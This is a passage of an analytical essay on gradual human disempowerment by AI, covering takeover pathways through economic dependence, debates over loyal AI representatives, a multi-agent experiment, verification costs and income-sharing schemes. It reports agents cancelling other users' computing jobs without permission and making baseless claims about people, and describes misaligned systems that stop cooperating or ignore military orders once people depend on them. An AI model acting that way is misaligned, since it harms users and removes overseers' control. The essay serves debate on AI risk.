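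Faster AI progress could shorten a gradual scenario. Suppose AI needs another 20 years (an invented figure) of progress at the 2024–25 pace before it can replace people in most institutions. At 1.3 times that pace it would take about 15 years, at twice the pace 10, and at three times the pace just under 7. If the pace began at double and then doubled again every year, it would take about 3 years, though nobody has shown that it will keep doubling.

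Institutions may change more slowly than AI improves, because companies have to reorganise and regulators have to approve automated services. A shortage of compute could also delay automation, as in Restrepo's model. It is therefore plausible that people could lose most of their influence over work done on computers within a few years, but less plausible that they could lose it over every farm, hospital and police force that quickly.

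Governments are slow too. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from first proposal into force. If AI transformed most office work in the same time, the loss of influence would still be gradual in the sense that it had no single decisive moment, but it would be too fast for the usual political process to keep up.

Critch includes a fast version of the production web. Automated organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. They hire about 100,000 carpenters to build free houses, then replace them with robots, with generous severance pay. In the second year, the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories. The mechanism is the same as in the slower stories, but people have only months to recognise it.

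### How one scenario can lead to another

Economic dependence could make a takeover much easier. While people still do most of the work, switching off an AI system that behaves suspiciously is inconvenient but possible. But if the insurer switched off its AI after the layoffs, the 100 remaining employees couldn't keep up, and 7,200 undecided claims would pile up every working day. Soon after the layoffs, it could rehire its old staff, but ten years later few people would know how to do the work.

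A hospital or power company in the same position couldn't wait while it trained replacements. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees to survive. A misaligned AI wouldn't need to defeat an army if turning it off would also cut off the water supply. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would have a reason to stop cooperating at this point.

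Automating the government itself could make a violent takeover unnecessary. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They may then order other systems to step in and find that those don't obey either. The leaders still hold office, but automated systems have replaced the soldiers and officials who might once have carried out their orders.

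The damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario would help a takeover in another way. In AI 2027, a leaked memo gives the public a chance to pressure the company. If people had spent years surrounded by convincing fakes, many might dismiss such a memo as another fake.

Preventing a takeover can create other dangers. Scenarios of power concentration begin with a situation like the less deadly ending of AI 2027, in which a few people control AI that obeys them. Those people would have little economic need for everyone else, as the intelligence curse predicts. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, along with many separate bodies that monitor slower harms. The central controls would make it harder for a misaligned system to go undetected. But whoever ran them would have considerable power over the most capable AI, and the monitoring bodies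 would have to be independent enough to notice any abuse of that power.

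## Would AI systems that follow their users' wishes prevent the loss of human influence?

In the insurer example, only the company had AI. If each policyholder had an AI system too, it could read the small print, notice that a valid claim had been waiting for four months and find thousands of customers with the same problem. It could then write to the regulator, join a lawsuit and move its user to another insurer, all in one afternoon. The claims handlers who might have refused the managers' order would still be gone, but the customers would be much harder to cheat.

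Researchers use the term "AI representative" for a system that advises one person and acts in that person's interest. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such systems but don't think they would be enough to prevent the loss of human influence. Their critics think AI that truly served its users would remove most of the danger.

### Why loyal AI might be enough

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) argues that gradual disempowerment is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people gain power over everyone else. People who own capital could have their AI invest it, though this doesn't help those who have none. AI could also govern well. Davidson thinks people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a wiser, well-aligned system could be a grave mistake.

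Davidson also argues that aligned AI would foresee a loss of human control. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If truthful assistants told all of them that they were about to lose control, he finds it hard to see why they would carry on. He accepts that everyone else might lose influence, but he classifies that as a problem of power concentration.

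Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could have millions of AI systems work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were loyal enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows for a case in between, in which the systems don't sabotage the research but also don't care whether it succeeds.

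Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks the problem would be mostly resolved if everyone had an aligned AI representative. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, expects these representatives to notice when shareholders are losing control of a company or voters are losing control of a democracy. To make them available, he would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, with safeguards against uses such as making bioweapons. These firms could then compete to offer the most loyal version. He isn't sure that good representatives would arrive before people had lost much of their influence.

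### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt's view relies on an idea named after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. In some board games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

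Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, describes the assumption that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy that misaligned AI might use to gain influence, and gain about as much from the same resources. For example, suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of people control 1% each. If every group uses its resources as well as the AI does, there is no reason to expect the AI to end up with more than 1%.

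This works only if keeping AI aligned doesn't permanently slow people's growth. Suppose both sides could grow by 20% a year. If people give up one year of growth to do alignment research, their share falls from 99% to 98.8%. But if keeping AI aligned holds their growth to 10% every year, their share falls to 50% after about 53 years. These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate one of the main disagreements between Greenblatt and David Krueger. Greenblatt expects something closer to a one-time delay, while Krueger expects people to keep having to choose between safety and performance.

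The assumption can also fail for people who have nothing to invest, since copying a rich person's investments won't help them. One reader asked Greenblatt what a menial worker's representative would bargain with once robots did the job better. The worker would still have a vote and perhaps some savings, which is why Greenblatt wants representatives to arrive early.

Votes are harder to copy than investments, though. Davidson points out that a careful minority with 1% of the world's wealth could keep its 1%, but if a majority voted to waste the resources of space, the minority would be outvoted. Some people also may not try to keep their influence. Christiano worried that they might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

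Even if the assumption holds perfectly, it protects only each side's share. It doesn't stop the competitors from making the total smaller.

### Two firms with obedient AI

In an example with invented figures, two equally large insurers use AI that does exactly what their managers ask. Each earns $13 million a year before paying $3 million for people to check the AI's decisions. An insurer that stops checking can settle claims faster, so it takes $4 million of profit from a rival that still checks. But unchecked AI makes mistakes that damage trust in the whole industry, so each insurer that stops checking also costs both of them $4 million.

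| Yearly profit in $ million (A, B) | B keeps checking | B stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checking** | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| **A stops checking** | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 million more by stopping. The same is true for B, so both stop and earn $5 million each instead of $10 million. Their AI systems could predict this perfectly and warn both boards, but the warning wouldn't change the payoffs in the table. Strategy stealing still works as expected, since each firm keeps half the market by copying the other, but the market is worth half as much.

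An enforceable agreement does change what the firms earn. If a firm that stops checking has to pay a $5 million fine, it earns $8 million instead of $13 million when the other keeps checking, and nothing instead of $5 million when both stop. Each firm then earns more by checking, whatever the other does, so neither pays the fine. But someone has to detect violations. If a regulator catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed $6 million to outweigh the $3 million a firm gains by not checking.

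The firms might also cooperate without a regulator. Davidson thinks world leaders and AI executives would probably face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each insurer promises to keep checking until the other stops, and then to stop for good. An insurer that breaks the promise gains $3 million in the first year but loses $5 million in every later year. Keeping the promise is better as long as a dollar next year is worth at least 37.5 cents today, which is true for almost any company that expects to survive.

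Krueger doubts that groups whose AI keeps people in charge would survive competition. He imagines two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but adds that its people must stay in charge. The more powerful team then survives, and Krueger expects that to be team A, with its people no longer in control. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. He added that team B's AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide what to do with what the team gains in the long run. Greenblatt's reply is convincing if alignment takes few extra resources and a small lead isn't decisive. It is much less convincing in an arms race where a few months' lead might settle the outcome.

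Rival countries may also be unable to check each other's AI systems. Arguing against his own view, Davidson describes two countries whose AI systems are trying to negotiate a deal. Each AI would need to inspect the other's code and training data before trusting it, but neither country will allow this because the inspecting AI might pass on the country's secrets. Krueger's reply adds that even willing partners may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating.

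Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI aligned with ordinary people is the biggest reason for hope. But he pointed out that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they may have done before the First World War. AI might help clickbait producers agree to make better videos, but it would also help each of them compete for views, and he doesn't know which effect would be larger.

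### An experiment with personal agents

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people who have to share something each send their own AI agent to deal with it. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a deadline for adding their work to a project, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips together. Nobody could get everything they asked for, but sensible compromises existed.

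In each scenario, they compared a team of personal agents that could message one another with a single agent that served everyone. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario and tested up to five models, all older than today's best. These are the results for two of the models.

| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: personal agents / one shared agent | Sonnet 5: personal agents / one shared agent |
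|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Software deadline | Value of work added in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |

In the food and travel scenarios, the shared agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

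The agents' failures rarely came from fighting for their users. In the computing setting, many agents never acted. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of the agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. In the group bookings, the special request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of team runs, but that agent had often ordered before reading it. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message one another, though they could still share notes about patients.

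Some of the behaviour was more worrying. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In most of the group bookings, at least one agent made a change that violated the special request. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made a claim about someone without any basis. A Claude model judged whether agents had permission or had made things up, and nobody compared its judgments with a person's.

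Simple rules fixed much of this. With better instructions, Opus 5's clinic teams reached 95.3%, well above the shared agent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings without any changes, 45.5% of the Opus 5 teams got the request right. That rose to 73.1% when the software made agents read their messages before ordering. Adding an agent to manage the computing budget also helped, and when that agent was told to put the most valuable work first, teams of four or eight did better than the shared agent.

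These results give some support to both sides. They show that loyal representatives don't always produce good results for the group, even when the tasks are easy and a fair compromise exists. But the agents failed mostly through clumsiness, which better models or better rules could fix, whereas the two insurers stop checking because they benefit from doing so. The successful fixes needed someone with the authority to impose them. In the software setting, for example, a release manager decided whose work mattered most. If one agent or manager set priorities for a whole society, people would have to worry about who controlled it.

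### Whose wishes does an institution's AI follow?

Davidson assumes that the people who run a state or company will control its AI. Kulveit disagrees because he thinks presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. He expects institutions to align AI with their own interests. He gives the historical example of the British king, who can't spend the taxes that officials still collect in his name.

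In reply, Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the state in general, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If it serves the president personally, a republic starts to become a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would probably resist. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice the first problem and change the AI's instructions, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

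Laws already limit what presidents can order, and most people would want a government's AI to respect those limits. But an AI that refuses illegal orders needs some way to decide which orders are illegal. People lose some control if they can't correct its interpretation, but if the president can correct it, the law does little to limit the president. Courts might solve this if judges still understood the cases well enough to decide for themselves.

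Companies and states would also have better AI than most people. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asks readers to imagine that people hold 60% of the power to act in the world, and that companies and states hold 20% each. If AI makes all of them ten times as capable, the shares stay the same. But if, to use invented numbers, it makes people only twice as capable and the institutions ten times as capable, people's share falls to 23%.

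Today, a clever customer can sometimes outwit a huge company because the company also relies on human intelligence. Kulveit doubts that a cheap personal model would do as well against the most powerful model a company could afford. Even if the models were equally good, thousands of copies of a company's model could share one goal and all their information, while personal AI representatives would have to bargain on behalf of people who want different things. Kulveit thinks that representatives would still help but that people also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

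Governments might not allow AI representatives that are fully loyal to their users. Duvenaud points out that everyone wants AI to refuse to help terrorists, but a government might also object to AI that is very good at organising protests. It could keep obedient systems for itself and leave citizens with what he calls "hobbled civilian versions".

### When people ignore good advice

Even a loyal and capable AI representative has to persuade its user. Duvenaud notes that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers today, although better ones are available. Davidson suggests that AI companies might stop selling truthful systems on some subjects because customers prefer flattery, and then come to believe their own marketing. States might likewise prefer AI that justifies whatever they are already doing. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that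 commercial pressure against honesty would be so strong that nobody heard a warning, and he thinks AI companies' own employees would want the truth.

Krueger worries about people who understand the warning and go ahead anyway. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Others would then feel pressure to make similar deals to keep up. Or an aligned AI might honestly tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition and has a 90% chance of being aligned. Accepting once might seem reasonable, but after ten such gambles the chance that every successor was aligned would be only 35%, even though the AI followed its owner's wishes each time.

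### The cost of checking AI's work

People can rely on a loyal AI only if they have good reason to believe it is loyal. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the ability to check what AI does will become the scarcest resource in the economy. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling because computing gets cheaper every year, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The amount of work AI can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to verify.

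For example, suppose AI can inspect a building for $5 and an engineer charges $100 to check the inspection (these figures are also invented). Even if the AI's price drops to 50 cents, a checked inspection still costs more than $100. Suppose also that one unchecked inspection in 100 misses a fault that the engineer would have caught, and that the fault causes $20,000 of damage. Skipping the check then causes an average of $200 of damage per inspection. If the inspection company pays for only a quarter of the damage, skipping the check saves it $100 and costs it $50 on average, so it skips the check. The company would start checking if the law made it pay for more than half of the damage.

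If this spreads widely, Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Hollow Economy," in which measured output soars but more and more of it only looks like what people wanted. The number of people able to check it also shrinks, partly because junior jobs disappear, as they did at the insurer, and partly because experts' records become training data for the systems that replace them. An AI used to check other AI may have the same blind spots, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did. Catalini and colleagues recommend better monitoring tools, more training for human checkers and laws that make companies pay for the harm their AI causes.

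Davidson could reply that aligned AI needs less checking and would help people do the checking that remains. That is plausible, but someone would first have to establish that the AI was aligned. Krueger expects strong evidence of alignment to remain expensive even if the AI is trustworthy, so companies willing to trust it without that evidence would move faster than those that waited. The two insurers would also be tempted to go ahead without it.

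### Which meaning of "aligned"?

Much of this disagreement comes from what each side means by aligned AI. Kulveit defines it modestly as AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. By that definition, which is close to intent alignment, Kulveit, Krueger and Duvenaud are right that alignment isn't enough, because the two insurers' AI is aligned in this sense and both firms still get an outcome neither wants.

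Davidson and Greenblatt have a higher standard in mind. Their AI tells people hard truths, understands what they would want after careful thought and helps them reach lasting agreements. If everyone had such a representative early enough, and it was about as capable as the AI that companies and states used, people could probably keep most of their influence, as Davidson and Greenblatt argue. Kulveit accepts that if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, gradual disempowerment would require misalignment. But that definition is already close to societal alignment, so using it assumes much of what the two sides dispute.

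They still disagree about the modest meaning. Davidson thinks that if AI resolved conflicts as well as a fairly competent person, the people in charge could use it to protect themselves, so he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Even if he is right, people with no AI representative and nothing to bargain with would have to hope that those in charge wanted to protect them too.

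## Would sharing the income from AI keep people influential?

If people have nothing to bargain with, the obvious remedy is to give them money. A government could tax the companies that profit from AI and pay everyone else, or people could own part of those companies. Such proposals often mix the aim of replacing lost income, so people can still pay their rent, with the aim of preserving influence, so companies and governments still have to care what people want. But income doesn't necessarily bring influence. The British king, for example, has a large income but doesn't decide how the country is run.

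Money brings some influence. People with a secure income can boycott a company, fund a campaign or hire a lawyer. How much influence they keep depends on whether somebody else can take the income away and whether they control anything beyond their own spending.

| Scheme | Who pays? | Who controls the money? | What must remain true? | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments to everyone | Taxpayers, increasingly the owners of capital | The legislature | Capital stays taxable, and voters can punish cuts | Spending power |
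| Privately owned shares | Savers, or a government that gives shares away | Managers and controlling shareholders | Courts protect small owners | A vote in the company, if the shares carry one |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever fills the fund | Its managers and the politicians above them | Nobody raids the fund | Depends on who votes its shares |
| Tax on AI use | AI companies, their customers or both | The government that collects it | Officials can measure the use | Little, unless it slows automation |
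| Windfall clause, a firm's promise to give away part of any extreme profits | The firm | Whoever the contract names | The firm stays bound by its promise | Little |

### What tax rate would restore incomes?

Suppose a country has 10 million adults and a national income of $1 trillion. The labour share is 60%, so the average adult earns $60,000. AI then cuts the labour share to 20%. If national income stays the same, the average wage falls to $20,000, while capital income doubles to $800 billion. Paying every adult $40,000 would cost $400 billion, so the government would have to tax capital income at 50%:

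tax rate = (old wages − new wages) ÷ new capital income

Growth makes this much easier.

| National income after automation | Average wage | Payment needed to reach $60,000 | Tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20,000 | $40,000 | 50% |
| $1.5 trillion | $30,000 | $30,000 | 25% |
| $2 trillion | $40,000 | $20,000 | 12.5% |
| $3 trillion | $60,000 | $0 | 0% |

If the economy triples, people earn as much as before without any payment. But capital owners now receive $2.4 trillion, six times as much as before, and can outbid everyone else for land or political advertising. For everyone else to keep 60% of national income, the tax would have to be 50%, however fast the economy grew. A government could therefore fully restore people's incomes and still leave them relatively disempowered.

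These rates leave out existing taxes. Suppose the government used to take 30% of wages and 25% of capital income, and wants to maintain public services. Without growth, it would have to tax capital income at 62.5% to fund both the services and the payments. Companies might also move profits abroad. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) studies combinations of faster growth, job losses and a higher capital share in the United States, and describes the size and timing of these changes as highly uncertain.

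Drago and Laine worry that the money could arrive too late. They cite economic modelling in which growth fast enough to fund a generous basic income comes only with general-purpose robots, and office workers could lose their jobs before then. They also doubt that governments would pay people who aren't citizens, which would leave out most of the world if a few countries collected most of the AI income.

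### Who could stop the payments?

In the version without growth, two-thirds of the average adult's income comes from the government. A majority in the legislature could cut these payments in a single budget. A finance minister could freeze them while prices rose, and officials could attach conditions to them. A large AI company might not have the power to stop the payments, but it could threaten to leave the country unless taxes fell.

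Wages are insecure too, but a worker who loses a job can look for another employer. People who receive the payment have only one payer, which would save $40 billion a year by cutting the payment 10%.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later ruled that this was legal. A candidate who promised to restore the full payment won the next election for governor. So the dividend was easy to cut, but voters could punish the people who cut it. Most Alaskans also had other income, and the cut cost each of them only about $1,000. People who lived on the payment would have a stronger reason to resist a cut but fewer resources to fight it.

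### Could people live on capital instead?

Many investors already live on capital without working, and few expect the government to seize their savings. Davidson thinks many people could do the same with AI investing for them. Kulveit objects that property rights depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson replies that property already depends completely on the state, and asks why switching from wages to capital income would change that.

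One answer is that a wage limits the harm to people if the state stops protecting their property. Suppose one person earns $60,000 a year and has $200,000 in savings, while another has no job and lives on $1.2 million invested at 5%, which also brings in $60,000 a year. The state protects both people's property in the same way. If it confiscated that property instead, the first person would be poorer but could still buy food and start saving again, while the second would have no income and no way to earn one.

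Wealthy people can reduce this risk by spreading their property across several countries, but someone whose only asset is an account the government set up usually can't.

Access to investment is another problem. In 2025, one defender of the gradual disempowerment argument pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, because the companies were private. The other side replied that such rules would also bar AI systems from investing, so wealth would become concentrated among the people allowed to invest rather than pass to AI. Whether the wealth went to those investors or to AI might not matter much to the people who couldn't invest.

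Buying shares in AI companies became considerably easier in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Small investors in the United States, Japan, Britain and several other rich countries could take part in Anthropic's original offer, but India wasn't on the list, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. Anyone whose broker offers American shares can now potentially buy Anthropic's, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) explains. OpenAI is still private but expects to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

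The legal barrier has therefore mostly gone for Anthropic, but the financial one hasn't. Hughes reports in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* that small investors received about 15% of the shares on offer. That is only about 1% of the company, which was already worth around $1.5 trillion, so founders, employees and earlier investors had captured most of the gains up to that point. Replacing the $40,000 of lost pay in the example would take $800,000 of investments earning 5% a year. Few people have that much, and Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares.

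Owning shares may also bring little control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, while ordinary shareholders together hold the other 49.9%. A separate trust can elect and remove most of the board. Anthropic designed this structure to protect its public mission from market pressure. It may do so, but ordinary investors couldn't outvote the founders even if they bought every share on the market and all agreed.

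Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. If people received only the money, this would work much like any other public fund. A government could instead give each citizen the right to use a certain amount of compute, which they could sell, lend to a campaign or use to run an AI representative. That would give people something to withhold, as long as whoever ran the data centres respected their instructions.

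### Public funds and taxes on AI use

A public wealth fund owns investments for a whole population, so people benefit even if they have no savings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested funding one with a yearly tax on large companies, worth 2.5% of their market value and paid in shares. If Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion, it would owe $37.5 billion, or about $140 for each American adult. If the fund kept those shares and paid out a 4% return, each adult would get less than $6 after the first year.

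If the fund never sold any shares, though, it would own about 22% of each taxed company after ten years and about half after 28. Its influence would depend on who voted those shares. If politicians did, the government would gain both AI income and power over AI companies, and oil states show why that could be dangerous in a country without strong institutions. If citizens voted the shares directly, they would gain some influence. But in a company with Anthropic's rules, half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes.

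Taxes on AI use would raise money faster. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the small pieces of text that language models process. At a 10% rate, the government would collect 10 cents on every $1 a customer's use costs. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too.

AI companies have a reason to report too few tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would require cloud computing firms to check the counts. If that didn't work, the firms would apply an average rate for that type of model, and examine the model itself only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues list AI that people run on their own hardware as an unsolved problem.

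The insurer that replaced 900 employees spends $9 million a year on AI. A 10% tax on that spending would raise $900,000, while the state would lose about $5 million in revenue if none of the 900 found other work. The insurer might not pay the tax at all, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to provide other products or services. They want to avoid discouraging investment, but the exemption could leave much of the automation that replaces workers untaxed.

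Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Keeping an existing tax is probably easier than introducing a new one. But a later government could still repeal the tax, or keep collecting it and spend the money on something else.

### Promises to share extreme profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI firm to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. The promise costs little to make while such profits are unlikely, and the money could go to people in any country.

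For example, a firm might promise 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the firm made $3.2 trillion in profit, it would owe $400 billion. That would transform the budgets of many poor countries, but divided among 8 billion people it comes to $50 each. The promise would fail if a different firm made the profits, or if the firm kept its reported profits low by reinvesting everything. A company that rich might also be hard to take to court.

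Companies can change their arrangements for sharing income from AI, as OpenAI did. In 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake in the company instead.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This could do a lot of good, but people who receive charity have even less control than people who receive a public payment, because they can't vote the donors out.

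### What do OpenAI and Anthropic propose?

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The main one is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI growth and could pay out its returns. OpenAI leaves open how to fill the fund, and Altman's 2.5% tax is a separate suggestion. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes other options from the paper, including higher taxes on capital gains, company profits and "sustained AI-driven returns".

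OpenAI also wants access to AI to give people "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes", and wants workers to have a say in how their employers use AI. Both proposals address influence more directly than a dividend does, but neither would help a worker whose employer no longer needed workers.

Critics doubt OpenAI's motives. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* argues that talk of future abundance distracts from OpenAI's responsibilities today, and that governments would pay for infrastructure that benefits the company. Gardels shares some of this suspicion but thinks the plan is more ambitious than anything politicians have offered.

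Anthropic (2026) organised its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, around three levels of unemployment:

- **About 5%:** Give Americans investment accounts, help them retrain, and top up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs.
- **About 10%:** Extend unemployment insurance, and consider rules that slow the replacement of workers.
- **Above any historical peak:** Consider a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes, including taxes on AI use.

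The investment accounts build on an existing federal scheme for children. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that those accounts can hold only index funds, which track a whole market, and proposes allowing stakes in AI companies. Anthropic admits that such accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

The company is least specific about the worst case. It says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that level, and promises to pay its "fair share" without naming an amount. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further that month. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains. Anthropic has also committed $350 million, about 0.3% of what it and its founders raised in November's share sales,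 to economic research and a fellowship programme.

Anthropic would decide when to act by watching unemployment, wages and the labour share. These are good measures of lost income, but none of them measures political influence. The company also warns that some policies that protect jobs could do harm in the worst case, because they tie people's income to employment that no longer exists. That makes sense if the goal is to maintain people's income. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions also listen to people because they need them as workers. Slowing the replacement of workers could therefore preserve their influence for longer than a payment alone would. Anthropic supports slowing it only if every firm has to follow the same rules.

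### Is economic growth itself the problem?

All these schemes accept the growth of AI companies and try to share the proceeds. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that growth is the wrong goal. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to pursue wellbeing within environmental limits rather than a larger GDP. In their view, if the economy isn't aligned with human wellbeing, AI developed within it probably won't be either. They fear that developers would in effect train AI to pursue endless growth.

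They support a wealth tax and a basic income, but also want to change the purpose of the economy. Companies and governments would aim for enough instead of the maximum, and caps on resource use would stop efficiency gains from leading to more production. They would treat AI as a commons, a resource that a community owns and governs, and favour tools that people direct over agents that act on their own.

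This creates a problem for public wealth funds. Citizens who live on AI profits gain when AI companies grow faster, so they may vote against slowing those companies down even if the growth reduces their own influence. Alaskans have a similar reason to favour oil.

But giving up growth would make redistribution harder. In the example above, restoring incomes takes a 50% tax on capital income if the economy stays the same size, but only 12.5% if it doubles. A country that chose not to grow might also fall behind rivals that did grow, and Kulveit and colleagues think this competitive pressure is what would displace people. The link between growth and misaligned AI is also weaker than O'Neill and colleagues suggest, because companies pursue their own profits, not GDP, and a stagnant dictatorship could use obedient AI to ignore its people as easily as a growing one could.

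Their proposal for a commons doesn't depend on ending growth. A community that governed its own AI could receive money from it and also decide what it did, a power most of the other schemes don't offer. The community would still need courts or officials willing to stop a government or company from taking the AI.

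## Would people notice in time and change course?

Taxing AI companies, giving people shares or putting AI under community control all require people to act while they still have enough influence to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail how that influence might fade, but say much less about how people would respond. People who are losing their jobs and their say in politics usually speak out.

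### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, develops this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He finds that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' framework and in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario only makes things worse. For example, AI companies get richer, spend more on lobbying and face weaker rules as a result. Jedlička thinks a realistic scenario also needs feedback that works against the trend, such as layoffs that anger voters, who then elect a government that restricts layoffs.

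He blames technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

How people respond to events depends partly on how they interpret them. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and all withdraw their money. Similarly, layoffs caused by bad management will still make the public angry at AI if people believe AI caused them.

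People also organise against automation. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička points out that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. But people whose living depends on AI could organise too, and he imagines "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals". Relationships with AI might add to both groups, since some people grow attached to an AI companion while others feel controlled by it and rebel.

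Finally, the effects may differ by region. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections to soften the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tight control over how companies use AI. People might therefore lose influence in some regions and keep it in others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that becomes global and permanent.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues discuss open conflict only briefly, but he is a little unfair to them, because they explain why voters, journalists and redistribution might fail to correct the drift.

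His historical examples don't clearly favour him either. The Luddites lost after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, but the studios still needed them to write scripts. Resistance is most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

### Fear of AI could disrupt society first

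The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms human life. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a break in how society behaves, caused by people expecting that point to arrive. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests don't count. It could come years before the technological singularity.

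If enough people believe a prediction and act to prevent it, they can stop it from coming true. Their belief can also help make it come true, as in Kulveit and colleagues' example of students who skip university because they expect AI to take their jobs. The same belief could lead those students to vote for a party that protects the jobs. Nobody has shown which reaction would be stronger.

Jedlička doesn't claim to know how a social singularity would end. A revolt might stop AI development, or a government might crush the revolt and become stronger for decades. People might ignore warnings. Events might also follow the gradual scenarios for years until unrest broke out with little warning. Almost any course of events would fit his idea, which makes it hard to test, and he says he isn't offering a complete predictive model. He gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly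 and without resisting, but their resistance could still fail.

### Do slow organisations give people time?

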